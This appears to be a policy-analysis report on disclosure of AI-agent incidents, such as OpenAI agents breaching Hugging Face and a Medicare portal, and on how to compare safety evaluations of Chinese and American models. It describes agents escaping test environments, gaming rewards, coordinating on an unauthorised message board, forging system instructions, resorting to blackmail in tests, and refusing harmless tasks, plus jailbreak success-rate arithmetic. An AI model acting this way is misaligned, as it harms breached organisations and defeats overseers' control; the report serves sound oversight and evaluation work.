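On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027.

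The review's recommendations are weaker than some coverage suggests. HeadTopics reports that the government accepted "the creation of a criminal offence", but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is that departments consider options, including an offence for companies that fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harmful conduct by models they developed. The review also recommends only that the government "consider" a mandatory incident reporting scheme with deadlines.

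The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would address a difficulty with hacking laws, which generally target someone who means to get in. OpenAI says nobody there intended this breach. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under the new offence, prosecutors would instead have to show that the company took too little care. In this case, they could point out that the model was working on the open internet without the usual safeguards. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws.

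The review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses promptly, much as existing Australian rules limit what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible, so some protection would probably bring in more reports. But in a case like this one, most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and if the protection is too broad, a company could avoid a penalty by reporting first. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, would emphasize punishment instead, with criminal liability for the people in charge, because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to matter.

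OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the June breach. It answered to a parliamentary committee and to the press, and it promised technical help for the agencies and an Australian task force with independent experts.

The government has not published the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The emails showing the 12 August date became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

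### Hugging Face, Anthropic and a German wiki

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been breached. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that a group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a hacking evaluation. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each published a report.

OpenAI was best placed to explain how its own safeguards had failed. According to Colville's summary, the company named reward hacking as a main cause, meaning that the agents found an unintended way to score well on a task. They first escaped their isolated environment through an internal tool that OpenAI had given internet access, so the weakness was partly in OpenAI's set-up and not only in the model.

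According to METR's report, about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored answers, not at stealing them, so a developer that guarded only its answer keys would have missed this.

Two outside reports were published on the same day, so readers had more than OpenAI's own account. But METR and Redwood must have relied on OpenAI's records of the agents' behaviour, so they could hardly have found anything the company hadn't recorded.

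Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered more victims. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model got into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The disclosure showed that such breaches weren't unique to OpenAI, and that the earliest wasn't made public for about three months. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

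OpenAI was slower to speak about another case in Europe. In the spring, its agents had taken over a communally edited German website and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this on 5 September, after a Reuters investigation, and said that such incidents called for more transparency. According to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), OpenAI promised a new framework for reporting such events within weeks. By then, the company had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks and hadn't told Australia.

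The public first heard of these four cases from a victim, a developer, a news agency and a prime minister. None became public through an AI incident-reporting law. The four cases are a small part of the total, since OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents by early October.

### What Chinese developers have admitted

No Chinese developer has disclosed a comparable breach of someone else's systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 to see what the laboratories admit.

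| Developer | What its papers report |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached the code-sharing site GitHub although other channels were closed to it, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test, including on GitHub |
| Moonshot | Early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training |
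| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards in mathematics and chatbot training, with nothing on escapes |

DeepSeek's admissions are the most detailed. Colville finds no report of a model escaping a properly secured environment or causing an incident in another organisation's systems, and no outside evaluator has produced evidence of either.

The papers leave some things out, however. Moonshot didn't mention any tendency of its models to leave the test environment in search of answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August, in an environment that wrongly allowed access to some websites, the model went straight to GitHub. This wasn't a breach, because the site was open to it, but similar behaviour preceded the American breaches.

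Chinese law wouldn't necessarily make a more serious case public. Under the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025, companies have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If an agent from a laboratory in Hangzhou had broken into the Medicare portal, the Chinese authorities might have received a report while the Australian government, including Services Australia, heard nothing. The Chinese authorities would then have known more about the incident than OpenAI had to tell any American agency about its breach.

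Colville thinks the victim is also a less reliable source in China. This is likely if the victim is a Chinese company under the same rules. The problem matters less across borders, because Hugging Face would presumably have disclosed the attack whoever was behind it. But a foreign victim can disclose a breach only after noticing it, and Services Australia didn't notice its breach.

Voluntary disclosure can be uncertain. Z.ai kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found in other people's software, and claimed that all of them were already public. It later took the list down, and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville concludes that such channels depend on the government's discretion, since Beijing regulates how companies disclose flaws.

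The timing fits, though Colville doesn't cite an order to Z.ai. A company could have an innocent reason to use an official database, since security researchers everywhere withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason is weak if, as Z.ai said, the flaws were already public. The list recorded flaws in software, not misbehaviour by the model, so its removal is only indirect evidence of how Z.ai would handle an incident of its own.

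### Judging a developer by its disclosed incidents

OpenAI has by far the longest public record of incidents, Anthropic has a shorter one and the Chinese developers have none of this kind. It would be a mistake to read this as a ranking. The number of incidents a developer discloses is

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share published

Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in a year. Developer A notices 40 and publishes all of them, while Developer B notices 20 and publishes 10. A's public record shows four times as many incidents as B's, although both had the same number.

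More testing can raise the number of known incidents, because the developer notices more of them and because there are more chances for something to go wrong. The breaches at Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic's three organisations all happened during training or evaluation. A developer with less computing power would run fewer agents and probably have fewer incidents, even if its models were no safer. Chinese developers may also have had fewer incidents because their models were somewhat weaker at hacking.

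#### How hard each company looked

A count of incidents means little without the number of runs behind it. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI searched billions of runs and found at least five affected sites. Suppose OpenAI's search was ten times as large and that a run and a transcript are about the same thing. If Anthropic's models misbehaved exactly as often as OpenAI's, it would expect to find half an affected site, and the chance of finding none would be

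e^−0.5 ≈ 61%

So Anthropic's clean result in Australia would be expected even if its models were no better. The calculation treats the five sites as separate events, but one agent may have visited several of them, which would make a clean result even more likely.

OpenAI has published a few of the figures needed to calculate its incident rate. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Readers would also need to know how many runs had internet access and how reliably the search detects a breach. Chinese developers have published no comparable account of a search.

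#### Incidents that outsiders find first

Cases that outsiders discover without the developer's help can show how complete its own record is. Suppose victims and journalists find ten incidents for each of the two developers above. Eight of the ten were already on A's list of 40, but only two were on B's list of 10. A's list probably covers about 80% of its incidents and B's about 20%, which gives the right total for both:

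A: 40 × 10 / 8 = 50

B: 10 × 10 / 2 = 50

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the two lists are independent. The Medicare incident wouldn't count as an outside discovery, because the government learned of it from OpenAI. Victims and developers are also both more likely to notice the most disruptive incidents, so the method may overstate how complete a record is.

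Dates in a developer's internal records can show whether it failed to notice an incident or hid it, which even a good estimate of this kind can't do. The documents tabled in Canberra show that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone there, so part of the delay was in disclosure rather than detection. An embedded evaluator or a regulator with access to a developer's logs could check such dates routinely. Whistleblowers could reveal some of them, but Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy.

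This method doesn't yet work for the Chinese developers, because outsiders have found no breaches to compare with their records. Giving different companies' models the same test is more useful here, since the result doesn't depend on developers' willingness to report. In September Alibaba tested its own Qwen3.8 alongside rival models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. GLM-5.3 showed the strongest tendency to try to get out of the test environment in search of answers, though Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba competes with the other three companies and didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded, but outsiders can repeat much of the test because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

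Foreign readers can't download the logs of Z.ai's training runs, which is where an incident like the one in Australia would appear. The Chinese authorities may have some of that information, because companies have to report serious incidents to them. If the authorities published even a yearly count for each developer, including zeros, foreign readers could begin to tell which developers had no reported incidents and which had incidents that weren't made public.

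## What two test results must share before they can be compared

Giving two companies' models the same test avoids relying on what each company chooses to report, but the results can still mislead if the testers ran the models under different conditions. Seven conditions matter most.

| What has to match | A result that shows why |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its Terminal-Bench score from 31.2 to 42.3 |
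| Safeguards | In CAISI's refusal tests, the American models had filters and GLM-5.2 had none |
| Elicitation | A token budget ten times larger improved results in UK AISI's network attacks by up to 59% |
| Language | Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| Question set | GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but 36 behind on PortBench |
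| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success |
| Threat | GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack but never refused to develop an exploit |

A tester can vary one of these conditions to measure its effect, as long as the others stay the same. Which conditions should match also depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital choosing between two chatbots should compare them with the filters each host uses. Someone who wants to know which developer trained its model more carefully needs results for both models without filters.

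### One jailbreak with two success rates

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to an open-weight model, all using the same jailbreak, and 40 get past the model's trained refusals. The developer also offers the model through an API, where a filter blocks 36 of the 40 harmful answers, so 4 reach the user. The downloaded weights have no filter, so all 40 answers reach the user.

Both success rates are correct, but they answer different questions.

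| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often does the jailbreak work on the developer's API? | 4 in 100 |
| How often does it work on a copy that a company runs without a filter? | 40 in 100 |
| How well does the model's own training resist it? | It fails 40 times in 100 |
| How well does the filter catch what the model lets through? | It stops 36 of 40 |
| How often could a skilled attacker get harmful answers from the weights? | At least 40 in 100 |

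The last figure is a minimum because an attacker with the weights can retrain the model, as researchers did with Kimi K2.5. The filter's 90% score doesn't measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, and a filter that blocked every request would score 100%.

In the same example, the jailbreak gets 10 of the 100 requests past the training of another developer's closed model, and that model's filter stops half of those, so 5 succeed. The open model is slightly safer through the API, where 4 requests succeed against 5, but its training is much weaker, letting through 40 against 10. A tester who downloads the open model and uses an ordinary account for the closed one will find 40 against 5. That eightfold difference is useful to a company choosing between these two ways of getting a model, but it overstates the fourfold difference in training and reverses the order of the two API products.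 CAISI's jailbreak comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones may include some of this effect.

An attacker's chance of success can also be higher than the success rate per request, because an attacker can try again. If someone tried 25 phrasings of a request, and each had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, and a company hosting the model may close the account long before the 25th attempt. Nobody can cut off access in this way for someone running the weights on their own computer.

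### What 30 requests or ten runs can show

Even when all seven conditions match, a small test may be unable to separate two models. If a model refuses all 30 harmful requests in a test, its measured failure rate is 0%. But a model that fails 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of a clean result:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. For 30 requests that is

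1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Dividing three by the number of requests gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%. So a perfect score on 30 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. A service that received 10,000 such requests a month could answer almost 1,000 of them. To bring the limit down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 requests without a failure.

Agarwal reports this kind of uncertainty in the *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested for comparison, never resorted to blackmail in 100 runs, and the audit gives a range of 0 to 3.6% instead of a bare zero. (The limit is slightly above 3% because Agarwal uses a stricter convention.)

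Comparing two small samples is harder still. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs and a leading closed model in six of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for counts this small, assumes that the two models are equally good. Given seven successes in 20 runs, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as one and six. There are 77,520 ways to choose which seven runs succeed, and in 4,440 of them, or about 5.7%, one of the models gets at most one success.

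*p* = 4,440 / 77,520 ≈ 0.06

At *p* = 0.06, the difference isn't statistically significant by the common convention that *p* must be below 0.05. One more success by the closed model would have lowered *p* to 0.02, below the threshold. With 20 runs each and the same proportions, *p* would be about 0.002. The test was very small, but its result is still fairly strong evidence of a difference, and it doesn't show that the models are equally good. The number of steps each model completed adds evidence that a count of successes leaves out.

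Larger tests have the same problem when the gap is small. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that scores 83 out of 100. On similar questions, its score could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may not be better. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the tester can learn more by looking only at the questions that one model solved and the other didn't. Suppose the second model solved everything the first did and four more. If each of those four questions had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one 12.5% of the time, so this result wouldn't establish that the second model is better.

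### Changing the questions or several settings at once

CAISI added questions to its political test for Kimi K2 Thinking and expanded the "narrative flags" it uses to detect Party narratives in the answers. It warned that the new scores "are not directly comparable" with those in its DeepSeek report.

Suppose a model repeats a Party narrative in its answers to 10 of 100 questions. The tester then adds 100 questions on more sensitive subjects, and the model does so for 40 of them. Its score rises from 10% to 25%, although the model has not changed.

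Kimi's 26% in Chinese therefore can't be compared with the 12% that Ticong reported for DeepSeek V3.1 in September. CAISI rightly included R1 and R1-0528 in the new test, so Kimi can be compared with those two.

Two tests may differ even if they share a benchmark's name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. The original is multiple choice, while OpenAI asked for open answers, which are harder because the model can't pick from a list. The change probably made the test better, but it means o3's score can't be compared with scores on the original.

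When two tests differ in several settings, it can be hard to tell which setting caused a difference in results, as Agarwal's audit shows. Kimi K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of 100 runs on Moonshot's own service, but in 22% or 26% when another host ran the downloaded weights, depending on which of two scoring methods Agarwal used. The gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the set-ups also differed in their reasoning and filter settings.

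The cause is clearer for refusals. K3 appeared to refuse 70% of harmless requests on Moonshot's service but only 4% at the other host. Agarwal attributes the difference to Moonshot's filter, because most of the harmless requests got an empty answer. One person carried out the audit, and the refusal figures in its appendix don't match those in its text, so its numbers are better treated as rough estimates. Agarwal's recommendation to report a range of results across set-ups, instead of a single score, is still sound.

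### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have measured how much their results can differ when they test the same model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their association, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published the scores.

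| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, including questions with no answer) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes had planned to run GSM8K in much the same way. When they shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found that their tests accidentally differed in how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much the model could write while reasoning. Correcting these differences removed nearly all of Singapore's gap.

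The three institutes deliberately tested the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent more time refining the instructions it gave the model, while the other two gave only basic instructions. All three scores are valid measurements of the same model. If each institute had tested a different company's model, readers would probably have attributed the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest scores to a difference between the companies.

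In the next exercise, published in February 2025, the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, joined by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

The same nine members ran the largest exercise so far, this time with agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. The United States didn't take part, although the participants used CAISI's version of the Cybench hacking puzzles.

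#### Nine languages

To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. People who knew each language judged whether the agent had behaved acceptably.

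The larger, closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open one passed between 14% and 35%. Neither model was safer in English across all types of task. The closed model's pass rate was 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a difference of about 15 tasks. If the English and Farsi results are treated as two separate samples, even that difference isn't quite large enough to rule out chance. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once.

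The Farsi results also show how a weak model can look safe. On leaks of sensitive information, the open model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed these results, found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspects that the model was less able to follow the malicious instructions in that language. If so, the model's pass rate could fall as its Farsi improves. The same caution applies to any comparison between a strong model and a weaker one, because an agent that can't complete an attack may get the same mark as one that refuses.

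The pass rates also measure overcaution, not just safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task because the task contained a hidden malicious instruction, even if it leaked nothing. Seah and colleagues recommend separate results for each type of task, which would keep an overcautious agent and a dangerous one from getting the same overall score.

#### The judges

Two other language models graded the same transcripts, and the institutes compared their grades with those of the human graders. One model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. If human graders passed 25 agents out of 100, and a model passed those 25 and another 25, it would disagree with the humans on 25% of the agents, but its pass rate would be 50%, twice the human figure.

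The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. Using the same judge for every language therefore doesn't guarantee the same standard. A model could look less safe in Chinese partly because the judge scored it more strictly in that language. This is a serious problem for any automated comparison of how Chinese and American models behave in Chinese and English.

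#### Hacking

In the hacking part, the British, European and Australian institutes ran two openly released models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 mostly easier puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. One model had mixed results on 49% of the InterCode puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 57%. An evaluator who counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds will report a much higher score from the same runs than one who averages all the attempts.

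The same settings didn't always affect the two models equally. One model's results got worse as the institutes raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, while the other's barely changed. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their summary of findings, apparently by mistake.) Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even for the model that often ran out of tokens. In UK AISI's later tests of stronger models, extra tokens helped a good deal, so a budget that is large enough for a weak model may limit a strong one's results.

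Faults in the test environment were a larger problem. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts at InterCode and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The model that ran into more faults may be better than its score suggests, though Seah and colleagues note that it could still have solved the puzzles in other ways.

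#### China's absence

China has not taken part in any of these exercises as a member of the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that individual Chinese experts joined some of the network's meetings in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina couldn't establish whether the organisers had kept China out or China had been too slow to set up an institute.

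China presented its counterpart, CnAISDA, in February 2025 as a consortium of eight existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. But CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory both do evaluation work, so China has organisations that could join an exercise.

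The exercises can reveal accidental differences in method before anyone mistakes them for differences between models. They can't be used to rank developers, because the two most recent reports were about improving methods and Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested. Correcting the code also wouldn't settle some of the disagreements that came up. For example, graders differed over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and privacy law on this varies between countries.

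### Measurement practices

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The most useful part separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for all models, but prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

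By that standard, CAISI was right to use Z.ai's own mathematics prompt to measure how capable GLM-5.2 was. An evaluator who wants to know how models perform with an ordinary user's instructions should give them all the same prompt. Evaluators have to state which of these is their aim, or readers can't tell whether a difference in prompts is a flaw.

The network also recommends that evaluators record who hosted the model, whether it was a compressed version, and whether its safeguards were on. It advises them to refine their prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on a separate set, which could start at 20 to 30% of the total. This prevents them from fitting the prompt to the test, but it can leave few questions for the final score. With 100 questions, the final score might use only 30, and a model that got 24 right could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 60 to 90%.

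The guidance covers capability tests that software can score. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of the disputed comparisons between Chinese and American models involve these omitted tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

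CAISI has drafted similar guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments on it until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents its practices as voluntary. A companion publication on statistics, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, says that common ways of reporting benchmarks may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

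### Reporting standards

A tester can follow all of this and still publish too little for anyone to check. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard called STREAM to fix that. They developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and other organisations, and it comes with a three-page template for developers. A report gets credit for stating, among other things:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active;
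- how the testers elicited its best performance;
- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is;
- what score would have shown that the model did or didn't have a dangerous capability;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Under the STREAM reporting standard, UK AISI's reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra would lose credit for not naming a checkpoint. STREAM formally covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

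STREAM assesses the report of a test rather than the test itself, so a developer could get full marks for describing a poor test thoroughly. This is reasonable, because a reader who has the details can see that the test was poor.

The Canadian institute's minimum list overlaps with STREAM but adds conflicts of interest, such as some Kimi K2.5 study researchers' ties to Anthropic. The institute also wants evaluators to keep part of each test set private to check whether a model has merely learned the published part.

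There is less agreement on format. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members and the companies they met in December 2025 couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be. A rigid template makes results easier to compare, but it may fit a test of agents badly if it was designed for multiple-choice questions.

Both proposals also depend on trust between governments when the details are sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, which would publish a statement about them. The Canadian institute names the network's members as suitable recipients for results that document jailbreak methods. This could work for OpenAI and the British institute, but DeepSeek would probably hesitate to send its biological test results to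 an American agency whose minister has called its products "adversary AI". American companies would have similar doubts about CAICT.

### Assurance levels for audits

Two reports with identical findings may deserve different degrees of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting what the company says.

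| Level | What it involves | When |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company and concerned mainly with particular systems | A starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; at AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

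An audit's assurance level (AAL) measures confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. A developer could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-2 audit because auditors see more at the higher level. Comparing two companies therefore requires audits at the same level, or at least treating a clean result at the lower level as weaker evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. That would make the condition about model versions much easier to apply, because a company couldn't keep citing a good result for a model it had since replaced.

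Under a definition of frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have qualified at its release, since CAISI put it eight months behind. But an audit at any level requires access to information inside the company, which downloaded weights don't provide, so CAISI could test V4 Pro thoroughly without DeepSeek's help but couldn't audit the company.

Auditors' access to AI developers depends on national law. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. An assurance level would show this difference but not remove it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free of political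 influence, and it is hard to think of a body that the Chinese government would allow into DeepSeek and that American readers would believe.

### Where values differ

Common methods help least when two governments want a model to behave differently, as with questions about the killings of June 1989. Using the same model version, language and questions would only show the governments' disagreement more precisely.

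Testers could still publish results that both sides can use by recording separately, for each political question, whether the model refused, whether it repeated an official narrative and whether its factual claims were accurate, without combining these into one score. A Chinese regulator and a foreign buyer could then draw opposite conclusions from the same table. They would still disagree about accuracy on some questions, but not about how often the model refused.

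The network isn't a neutral forum for this work, at least as the American government describes it, and China is unlikely to join on those terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Direct talks between the United States and China may be easier. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (November 2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They could start with threats that both governments already take seriously, such as attacks on computer networks and agents that break out of test environments. Both could report the model version, the filter settings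 and the number of runs without changing their views on what a model may say about politics.
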